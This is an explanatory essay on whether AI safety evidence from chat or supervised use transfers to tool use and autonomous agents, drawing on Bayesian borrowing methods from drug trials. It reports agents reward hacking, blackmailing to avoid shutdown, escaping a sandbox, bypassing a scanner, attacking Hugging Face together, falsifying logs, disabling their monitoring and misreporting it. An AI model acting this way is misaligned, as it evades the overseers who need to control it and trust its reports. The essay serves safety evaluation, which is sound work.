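An agent's conduct on one task can depend on what it saw other agents do during the last one. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents a shared record of their teammates' work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen only an empty record. A test that starts every task afresh would miss this effect.

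### From chat to tools

Under the bank's plan, the chatbot will start producing tool calls (structured instructions that software carries out) as well as words. Most safety training and testing has focused on words.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared how models behave in ordinary chat and with tools available, using matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave a model each harmful request once in each setting, then used fixed rules to check every tool call for forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval. The last two columns count only requests that the model had refused in chat.

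| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call on a refused request | The same, with added safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe tool call. Chat results would therefore have been a poor way to choose between them. Command R looks safest in the table partly because it made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

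Some of the gap may come from wording, since the prompts in the tool tests named specific tools and those in the chat tests didn't. The five models are also fairly small and open, but *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports a related problem in six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some runs, the model refused the request in its final message after it had already made the forbidden tool call.

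Even when hostile runs included added safety instructions, this happened in about 5% of them (219 times). In most of the fields tested, any call to a tool that could reach sensitive data counted as forbidden, so the total may include runs where the model looked up a record, recognised the problem and stopped. Looking up a private medical record is already a harm, but a bank may care more about whether money moved. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates unsafe advice, blocked attempts, and changes that take effect.

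Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in chat and is closely related to refusing. With tools available, this activity was weaker in four of the five models, and in all five, weaker activity went with more unsafe tool calls. Restoring it to its chat level stopped only some of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model made no call at all. Chat and tool use seem to share part of a mechanism for refusing, which would explain why refusals sometimes carry over from chat to tool use, but not reliably.

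### The same instructions in different models

A company that gives a model a new task usually also changes the software around the model, including the model's standing instructions. The company may hope that instructions that worked well elsewhere will have the same effect on the new task.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this hope with three models and four sets of instructions, on medical, legal and technical questions. One set left the model as a plain chatbot. Another told it to help users check its answers by stating its assumptions and how uncertain it was. Two raters who didn't know which instructions a model had received scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how much it helped users check it.

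The checking instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets of instructions, and Llama 4 Scout did best as a plain chatbot. A developer who had tested the checking instructions only on Claude and expected similar gains from the other two models would have been badly wrong.

The experiment was small, and Claude's maximum came from only 12 scored answers. It also measured help with checking, so it isn't direct evidence about harmful behaviour. But Cartagena and Teixeira found something similar for forbidden tool calls. Changing a model's standing instructions moved the share of safe runs by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. If a new task comes with new instructions, the developer should test the model and the instructions together.

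### Cheating in 25 scenarios

Behaviour can differ greatly between tasks even when they all involve tool use. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Average cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

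A buyer can't learn from these scores where a model cheats, because they are averages over settings. Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% could come almost entirely from one scenario, so a buyer should look at the results for the scenarios closest to the work the agent will do.

The ranking also changes with the kind of test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Google's models did worse than OpenAI's best on cheating. A model with a good general score can still do poorly on one kind of test. A weakness to indirect prompt injection, for example, would put an agent that reads customers' emails at risk.

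In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a lot.

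In AISI's most striking case, the institute had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. As with the failed upload at Anthropic, tests with only solvable tasks would have missed this behaviour.

Researchers keep finding new failures when they test models in new scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported that, in experiments, models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. A year later, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), they described models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, among other things.

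### Underspecification

Underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues described in 2020, is a theoretical reason to expect these surprises. A training process can produce many different models that do equally well on the available tests, so the developer can't tell from those tests which one they have. These models can behave differently on a new task, just as curves that pass through the same few points on a graph can diverge elsewhere.

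In the bank's old tests, for instance, every customer may have asked about their own account. A chatbot that protects customers' money would get the same score as one that does whatever the current user asks. The two would behave differently if someone tried to move money out of a relative's account. Another 10,000 questions from customers about their own accounts wouldn't help the bank tell them apart.

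OpenAI describes a more worrying version, which it calls reward-seeking. The model forms an idea of who or what is grading it and does what it expects the grader to reward. On well-graded tasks, this looks the same as good behaviour. Reward-seeking could even produce a general factor, because it would raise a model's scores on every behaviour that researchers grade. But this common disposition might not lead to good behaviour on tasks that nobody grades or that graders judge badly.

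Developers can reduce underspecification by adding test cases in which the possible explanations predict different behaviour. The bank could include requests from relatives, requests that break a rule for a sympathetic reason, and transfers that can't go through. Testers learn more from one case that separates two explanations than from many in which both predict the same behaviour. But they can only separate explanations they have thought of.

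### Which changes of task are safest?

Evidence from one task carries over most safely to another when only the subject changes and the tools, permissions, standing instructions and form of output stay the same. If the chatbot has explained savings accounts honestly, it will probably explain mortgages honestly too, although it may know less about them. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* supports this, since its safety training still worked on restaged tasks where the permissions meant the same as before.

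Taking tools away is also fairly safe, because a chatbot without a transfer tool can't make a bad transfer. The bank would still have to check what the chatbot tells customers who ask for a transfer, since it might claim to have made one.

Evidence carries over least well when the new task has the model take actions instead of only writing text, offers a reward for cheating that the old task didn't, exposes the model to instructions from outsiders, or can turn out to be impossible. In each case, the model faces a choice that the old tests may never have presented. A task that also runs longer without human checks raises further problems.

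A little bridging evidence can reveal high failure rates. Suppose the bank takes 30 harmful requests that its chatbot refused in chat and repeats them with working transfer tools and fake accounts. Even if the chatbot were as good as Command R, which made unsafe calls on about 10% of such requests, the bank would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe call. But 30 requests would usually miss a failure rate of 1%, and ruling that out would take about 300.

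## When does evidence from closely supervised use hold for more autonomous use?

Suppose the bank's chatbot does well with the fake accounts, and the bank lets it make real transfers as long as an employee confirms each one. After six months, hardly any transfers have gone wrong, and the bank wants to stop the confirmations. The customers, task and model would stay the same. Only the chatbot's autonomy level would change, meaning how much it does between human checks and with what permissions.

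Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes levels of autonomy for coding agents. At level 2, a programmer gives the agent a task with a clear goal and limits, then mostly leaves it alone while staying near enough to interrupt. The programmer judges the work largely from evidence the agent supplies, such as test results and screenshots, so honest reporting by the agent matters much more than when a person reads every change.

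Higher autonomy usually brings several changes at once. The agent takes more steps before anyone checks, so it can build more work on an early mistake. Wider permissions make worse outcomes possible. The agent also carries more history, including instructions that may no longer apply, and it may encounter other agents. Nobody is there to catch the errors a supervisor used to catch.

### How much autonomy people already give

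Most agents still work for short periods at a time. Anthropic found that a typical turn in Claude Code, which ends when the assistant finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A developer who had tested only typical turns would have had little evidence about the longest ones.

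Many users have turned off approval requests themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the assistant to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. So a developer can't assume that people will stay at the autonomy level it tested unless the product enforces a limit.

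Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% of the actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. A Claude model made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone reviewed an agent's work later.

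Fewer approvals don't always mean less supervision. Experienced Claude Code users let the assistant run without approvals more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Interrupting works well when a long job is going off course, but is little help with a bank transfer that takes a second.

### Separating the system from its supervisor

The bank's record measures the chatbot and its employees together. Write p for the rate at which the chatbot proposes bad transfers, and c for the share of those that employees stop. The rate of bad transfers that go through is

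h = p × (1 − c)

Without the employees, the rate of bad transfers, h, rises to the rate at which the chatbot proposes them, p. Suppose the bank has seen two bad transfers per 10,000. If employees stop 13.6% of the bad ones, which is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers caught, the chatbot proposes about 2.3 per 10,000. Removing the employees then changes little. If they stop 80%, it proposes 10. If they stop 99%, it proposes 200, and bad transfers will become 100 times as common without them. The bank can't tell which case it is in from the count of bad transfers, because the count is the same in all three.

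If the bank logged every transfer that employees rejected, it could estimate p without removing any of those employees. It would count the bad transfers in the log and add the bad ones that went through. Such a log costs little, and a company that plans to loosen its supervision later should start keeping one now.

Supervisors also influence what the assistant does next, and the log doesn't fully capture that influence. When Anthropic looked at why users interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason (32%) was to provide missing technical context or a correction. Without that help, the assistant would have continued from a wrong assumption, and the supervised record contains few examples of what happens when it does.

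Supervisors also get worse with practice, at least at routine approvals. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the bank's employees are similar, they caught few of the chatbot's mistakes, and the old record is close to a record of the chatbot alone. That would make it a more reliable guide to unsupervised use.

But people may help more by reviewing plans than by approving individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, not safety. Even so, the bank might keep much of the benefit of human review by having employees approve the chatbot's plan for a complicated request and dropping the confirmation of each transfer within it.

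The bank could also replace its employees' approval with an automated check, as Anthropic did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is encouraging, but users chose the kind of approval themselves, and may have chosen differently for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions. The lower figure measures the model together with its check, so it isn't evidence about the model running without one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

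### How errors add up

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error at each step. If the errors are independent and the rate never changes, the chance of at least one serious error is about 0.1% over 10 steps and about 9.5% over 1,000.

Neither assumption is safe. The table compares this agent with two others, using invented numbers for all three. The second agent starts with the same error rate, but its rate rises steadily to ten times the starting value by step 1,000. The third makes serious errors only in the 1% of sessions with an unusual obstacle, where it has a 1% chance of an error at each step.

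| Agent | Chance of a serious error in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, independent errors | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Rate rises with length | 0.10% | 1.4% | 42% |
| Errors confined to a few sessions | 0.10% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The three agents look so similar in ten-step tests that it would take millions of sessions to tell them apart, but over 1,000 steps one of them is about 42 times as dangerous as another.

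There is evidence that failure rates can rise as runs get longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training the model to remember them helped it stay aligned for longer.

Persistence was another problem. When OpenAI's earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox (a restricted environment that keeps a program away from other systems), they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying. In one case, its user had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and posted the results after spending an hour finding a way out of the sandbox,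 so a ten-minute test would have missed the failure.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential to look for other systems' private solutions, and the model got around it. OpenAI argues that each step can look acceptable while the sequence produces something nobody would approve. An error rate per step is the wrong measure for such failures, because the error isn't in any one step. OpenAI now has a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it.

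Errors within a session also depend on one another, because all the steps share the same instructions and obstacles. Serious errors will therefore tend to cluster in a few sessions, as they do for the third agent. Such an agent does well on average, but a user with an error-prone session is almost certain to have a serious error if the session is long.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

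OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Each had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness, but some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined the attack.

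They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, so that they could fake a pass. They expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended weakness, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added that check.

Tests of single agents would have missed much of this behaviour. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the other agents. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

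Group influence also led agents to join the attack. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it would help the shared effort and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours, over 90% quickly joined. This fits Vaid's smaller experiment, in which agents cheated more often after seeing a teammate cheat successfully.

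A harmful tendency that is rare in individual agents can also be common in a large group of them. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would find a way to contact the others. A developer who tested 100 agents separately would have about a 10% chance of seeing this. Among 10,000 agents running together, at least one would almost certainly do it, and the others could then use the same channel.

The incident doesn't show how often agents would behave like this in ordinary work, because these agents had hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and the main model was an unusually persistent internal one. METR couldn't run new tests on that model and relied heavily on AI systems to read over 1,000 very long transcripts. METR also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

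The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of those METR examined, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. METR found only small trials of this, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But a developer who wants to use logs from the current level of autonomy to justify a higher one needs logs that the agents can't alter.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

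In October 2026, OpenAI reported two more cases, this time from internal coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent repairing a system turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Earlier, while searching the company's Slack history, it had been told not to send messages, and it treated this instruction as a reason to silence the alerts. Another agent, while moving a program, removed the program's monitoring to match a version it was copying, then told the user it hadn't removed it.

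According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra respectively, and OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that the company didn't class the two incidents among its most severe. OpenAI suggested that they might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

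Whatever their cause, these failures depend on autonomy. An instruction like "don't send messages" is harmless when a person is present to say that it applied only to the search. An agent working alone has to decide how far an earlier instruction extends. A record of supervised work contains few such decisions, and OpenAI is only now developing tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring.

Similar behaviour occurs outside OpenAI. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports on 8,600 transcripts from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from one organisation's own coding agents. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. In 1.8%, it seriously overstated its success, for example by declaring an unfinished task done.

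When an agent disables a monitor, it also damages the evidence for the next decision. A fall in alerts may mean the agents are behaving better, or that fewer alerts are working. The bank would need to check this with a monitor the chatbot has no permission to change, or by occasionally planting a known bad transfer and seeing whether it triggers an alert.

### Simulated tools

Developers would like to see how an agent behaves with more freedom before they give it that freedom. Williams and colleagues made progress toward this by simulating coding sessions that a judging model could hardly tell from real ones. This was a reasonably hard test, because the researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge.

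When GPT-5.4 was replayed on its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use. This match in behaviour matters more than whether the tool results look real. The method is therefore promising for forecasting how a new model will behave at the autonomy level that staff already allow.

The simulations provide much less evidence about higher levels of autonomy. Each one continues an existing session for only one more turn, so it doesn't show what an agent does after a week of work. The sessions also come from people who were supervising their agents to some degree. In addition, the simulator handles one agent at a time. If the July agents had run this way, the simulator would have invented a reply to any message one agent sent the others, or returned none, and the agents could not have formed a group.

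Rare failures are still hard to catch. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier cases and correcting for this afterwards, but this works only if the old sessions contain situations that could lead to the failure.

### Raising autonomy in stages

AI developers can release a system in stages, much as drug companies can study adolescents before younger children. The developer raises autonomy in small steps, collects data at each one, and decides in advance what result would make it stop.

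The bank could begin by dropping confirmations for transfers under $50 between a customer's own accounts, because it can easily reverse them. Next it might include payments to people the customer has paid before, then larger sums. Before each stage, it would write down a stopping rule, such as going back a stage after three bad transfers in the first 10,000, or after a single attempt to alter a log. If the bank set the rule after seeing the results, it would be tempted to decide that three bad transfers were acceptable, much as drug companies can choose limits that their data already meet.

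An intermediate stage can show whether errors grow faster than the number of steps. At 100 steps, the three agents in the earlier table have a 1.0%, 1.4% and 0.6% chance of a serious error, and several thousand sessions would be enough to tell them apart. A developer that stopped at 100 steps would therefore learn how errors were growing before it allowed 1,000. If it went straight from 10 steps to 1,000, it would find out only after customers had used the agent at that length.

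Each stage also needs a limit on the worst outcome, because monitoring often comes too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. So the bank can rely on monitoring for transfers it can reverse, but a person or another system has to approve irreversible transfers beforehand.

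OpenAI followed roughly this approach with its long-running model. It gave a limited number of staff access, saw failures that its tests had missed, and paused. It then built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added the monitor that reviews whole runs. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the ones they missed were low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

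This shows that staged release can find problems that tests miss, before many people are exposed to them. It is weaker evidence that the repairs will last. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, traces the failures to OpenAI training the model to keep working without giving up. If that is the cause, repairs guided by tests built from known incidents could prevent those incidents without removing the underlying tendency. Replaying old situations can't show whether the tendency is gone, because the next failure may come from a different situation.

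Staged release also assumes that behaviour changes gradually, but it can change suddenly with a new model. OpenAI's earlier models had a good record of staying inside their sandboxes partly because they gave up, so that record didn't show whether a model that kept trying would stay inside too. A developer should therefore start a new model at an earlier stage, even if the old model had reached the last one. The new model can move through the stages faster than the old one did, since the logs, limits and stopping rules already exist.

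Smaller steps don't remove the safe-to-dangerous shift, so some misbehaviour might still appear only at the final stage. But there were warnings at lower levels before the July attack. According to OpenAI's presentation, which METR cites, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and a model first gained administrator access to the shared system on 26 June.

A stopping rule is useless if nobody notices when agents break it. OpenAI didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By September, OpenAI had introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of complete runs, and an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. The October cases still happened, but this time OpenAI found them within days.

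The bank can reasonably rely on supervised evidence for the next small step if its logs record what employees stopped, the model hasn't changed, and the bank can reverse the worst transfer the new stage allows. The same evidence is much weaker support for a jump to full autonomy. The bank can't learn everything it needs to know about the largest irreversible transfers from smaller ones, and these large transfers are few enough that an employee can keep confirming each one.

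## How much should evidence from the tested setting count?

A company that raises autonomy in stages has a long record from the old setting and only a short one from the new. Suppose the coding assistant had two serious failures in 10,000 supervised tasks and none in a pilot of 200 unattended tasks. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The old record suggests a failure rate near 0.02%, but the pilot alone can't rule out 1%. The company's estimate of the unattended failure rate therefore depends on how much weight each supervised task should get.

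Drug companies have the same problem when a trial in children is small. E11A lets them add adult data to the analysis, weighted by how similar the two groups are. EMA describes two types of methods for borrowing this data. The company can fix how much to borrow before it sees the children's results, or it can use dynamic borrowing, where the amount depends on how well the adult and child results agree.

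### A weight fixed in advance

The power prior, the simplest fixed method, in effect multiplies the old counts by a discount weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.1, the 10,000 supervised tasks count as 1,000 tasks with 0.2 failures. The effective sample size is then 1,000, meaning the supervised tasks carry as much information as 1,000 observations from the target setting would.

The calculation also needs a prior, which is an assumption about the failure rate before any data come in. A common choice is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which acts as though the company had already seen half a failure and half a success. With a discount weight of a, the estimated failure rate is

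(0.5 + 2a + pilot failures) / (1 + 10,000a + 200)

Williams and colleagues also add half a failure to their counts, so they can compare rates even when a kind of misbehaviour never appears in a sample.

The table shows results for four weights. Given the prior and the weight, the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the upper bound.

| Discount weight | Effective sample size of the old record | Estimated failure rate | Upper 95% bound |
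|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25% | 0.95% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.17% | 0.65% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.058% | 0.20% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.025% | 0.054% |

Every row uses the same data, but the estimate changes tenfold and the upper bound almost eighteenfold. A company could get a low number just by choosing a high weight, so it should choose the weight and write down its reasons before the pilot begins.

If evidence from the tested setting counts at full weight, a pilot in the new setting hardly affects the conclusion. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) warns that in children's trials, adult results would often meet the usual criteria for success on their own if they were not discounted, regardless of the results in children.

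The prior also matters when there is little data. At weight 0, the entire 0.25% estimate comes from the half failure the prior added. Another common prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, would give 0.5%.

A discount weight makes the old record count for less but can't correct a known bias, because the record still pulls the estimate towards 0.02%. If reviewers stopped some harmful commands during the supervised tasks, the company knows that 0.02% is too low. EMA asks drug companies to adjust for known differences where they can measure them. The coding company should likewise first add back the failures that reviewers prevented, and then discount the corrected record for the differences it can't measure.

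### When the new data disagree

Now suppose the pilot had two serious failures in 200 tasks, a rate of 1%. If the true rate were 0.02%, fewer than one pilot in 1,000 would have two or more serious failures. Statisticians call this a prior-data conflict, meaning the new results would be surprising if the old evidence applied.

A fixed weight stays the same even when new data conflict with the earlier evidence. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) gives an example from a trial of the drug secukinumab. The trial's planners used data from 179 placebo patients in eight earlier trials to build a prior that counted as much as data from about 43 patients, with an expected response rate of about 26%. In the trial itself, one of six placebo patients responded, which fitted the prior well. If four of the six had responded, the observed rate would have been 67%, but the estimate would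 have risen only to 31%.

A mixture prior is one way to borrow dynamically. For the coding assistant, it would combine the assumption that the supervised record applies in full to unattended work with the assumption that the record is irrelevant and the company knows only what the pilot shows. The company gives each assumption a starting probability, say 50%, and then updates it according to how well that assumption predicted the pilot's results.

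The probability of two failures in 200 tasks is about 0.16% under the first assumption and about 1.5% under the second. The probability that the old record applies therefore falls from 50% to just under 10%, so the company's estimate comes mostly from the pilot.

| Method, with two pilot failures | Estimated failure rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0 | 1.24% | 2.7% |
| Fixed weight 0.01 | 0.84% | 1.8% |
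| Fixed weight 0.1 | 0.22% | 0.49% |
| Fixed weight 1 | 0.044% | 0.083% |
| Mixture prior, starting at 50% | 1.13% | 2.7% |

The mixture prior protects the company here, but the estimate still depends on the starting probability, which EMA describes as the prior belief that the extrapolation is plausible. If the company had started at 90%, the estimate would have been 0.66%, and at 99% it would have been 0.15%. EMA warns that a method may not be robust enough if small changes in such a number greatly change how the study performs.

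A mixture prior can also give too much weight to the old record after a clean pilot. If the pilot's 200 tasks produced no failures, the probability that the old record applies would rise from 50% to 96%. But that result is weak evidence of similarity, since it would be likely even if the unattended assistant were ten times worse. The probability rises so much because the second assumption is so vague that it treats failure rates above 50% as being as likely as rates below 50%. A clean pilot is strong evidence against those implausibly high rates, so it shifts probability from the second assumption to the first.

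If the rival assumption were instead a prior with an average failure rate of 0.2%, the same clean pilot would raise the probability to only about 56%. EMA similarly warns about priors that put too much weight on implausible values. The company should therefore compare the old record with a realistic alternative, such as an assistant that is several times worse without supervision.

### What borrowing costs

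*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) shows that dynamic borrowing has a downside for the standard kinds of test it covers, even though the method is meant to use old data only when they help.

In one example, researchers give a drug to 40 children and want to show that more than 20% respond. Without adult data, they require at least 13 responders, which keeps the chance of wrongly declaring success at 4.3% if the true response rate is 20%. Suppose good results in adults persuade them to accept 12. An effective drug is then more likely to pass, but the chance of a false success also doubles, to about 8.8%. Because the adult results are fixed, any method of borrowing from them amounts to choosing which results in children count as success, so researchers who keep the original error rate gain nothing by borrowing.

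Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to borrow relevant outside data has to give up strict control of this error rate and judge the method in another way. Giving up that control is reasonable if there is good evidence that the settings are similar, because very bad outcomes in the target setting are then less likely.

The coding company takes the same kind of risk. Suppose the unattended assistant fails in 0.5% of tasks, 25 times the supervised rate. A pilot of 200 tasks would have a 37% chance of showing no failures. If the company then gave the supervised record full weight, it would report a failure rate about 20 times too low. EMA asks drug companies always to report a conventional analysis of the children's data alone, and a developer could likewise report an analysis of its pilot data alone.

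### The similarity argument written out

Suppose the pilot had no failures, and the company finds from its log that, during the supervised tasks, reviewers stopped eight commands that would have caused serious failures. Counting those eight raises the record from two failures in 10,000 tasks to ten. The company could then argue as follows.

| Part of the argument | What the company writes |
|---|---|
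| Claim | On jobs of up to 50 steps, using files with backups and no live databases, the unattended assistant has a serious failure in fewer than 0.5% of tasks. |
| Situation similarity | The pilot tasks came from the ordinary work of the teams that will use the assistant. All of them fitted kinds of task in the supervised tests. |
| Response similarity | The model and its software are unchanged. In the pilot, the assistant proposed risky commands about as often as it did under supervision. |
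| Exposure similarity | The product enforces the step limit and permissions that applied in the tests. |
| Gaps | Reviewers sometimes corrected the assistant's assumptions, so the old record doesn't show what it would have done without help. The pilot is too small to reveal rare failures. |
| Bridging study | The assistant completed 200 unattended tasks on copies of files, with no serious failures. The company will run 400 more before wider release. |
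| Weight | 0.1, applied to the corrected record. The tasks and limits match, but the effect of the reviewers' help is unknown. |
| Withdraw the claim if | Two serious failures occur in the first 600 unattended tasks, a serious failure occurs in a kind of situation the tests left out, or the model changes. |

With these choices, the estimated failure rate is 0.12% and the upper bound is 0.33%, so the evidence supports the claim. The weight of 0.1 is still a judgement. It makes the old record count as 1,000 tasks, five times as many as the pilot, and someone else could reasonably choose a lower weight.

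A tipping-point analysis varies the weight until the conclusion changes, which shows how much depends on the choice of weight. *Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach* reports that this check has been used with regulators before. Here the claim holds for any weight above about 0.033. A sceptic who thought the old record should count no more than the pilot would choose a weight of 0.02, get an upper bound of 0.59% and reject the claim.

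The company and the sceptic don't have to settle this disagreement. If the next 400 unattended tasks also go well, the pilot will support the claim without borrowing evidence from the tested setting. When a failure rate of 0.5% is tolerable, running a larger pilot may be easier than defending how much weight to give that evidence.

The rule for withdrawing the claim can also lead to mistakes. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is about a 12% chance of two or more serious failures in 600 tasks, in which case the company would withdraw a true claim. If the true rate is 1%, there is about a 98% chance that the company would correctly withdraw the claim.

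### Failures too rare to test for

A larger pilot won't help much with very rare failures. By the rule of three, after n independent tasks without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from setting the chance of n straight passes, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for the failure rate p. The 299 straight passes needed to reject a failure rate of 1% are one case of this rule.

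The rule gives 1.5% for the 200-task pilot and 0.5% for 600 clean tasks. The first table's figure for the pilot is lower, at 0.95%, because the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior used there favours rates close to zero.

Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice in one in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including even one failure, and ruling out that rate would take about 30 million conversations without a failure.

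Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) covers requirements such as no more than one failure in a billion hours for software that keeps an aircraft flying. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, then sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

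Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that other evidence, such as experience with similar products or a careful development process, could add some confidence, but not nearly enough to support a figure of one in a billion. The coding company's borrowed evidence is limited in the same way, because even at full weight, 10,000 supervised tasks can't show that a failure occurs less than once in a million.

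*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) presents a similar calculation for driverless cars. The death rate for American drivers was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

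Measuring the rate of less severe events takes far less driving because they are more common. Human drivers have about 70 times as many reported injuries as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be evidence that a car matches their injury rate. This is useful evidence about deaths only if the same faults cause both injuries and deaths. A car that avoids minor collisions might still have a rare fault that kills someone at high speed.

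### Forecasting failures from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses another kind of near miss. A model's replies vary, so a request it refused once may get a harmful answer on another attempt. The researchers estimate the probability that a request would cause a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. A test with no failures can still show how close the model came to failing.

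Suppose the most dangerous of 100 test requests has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous of 10,000 will have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance.

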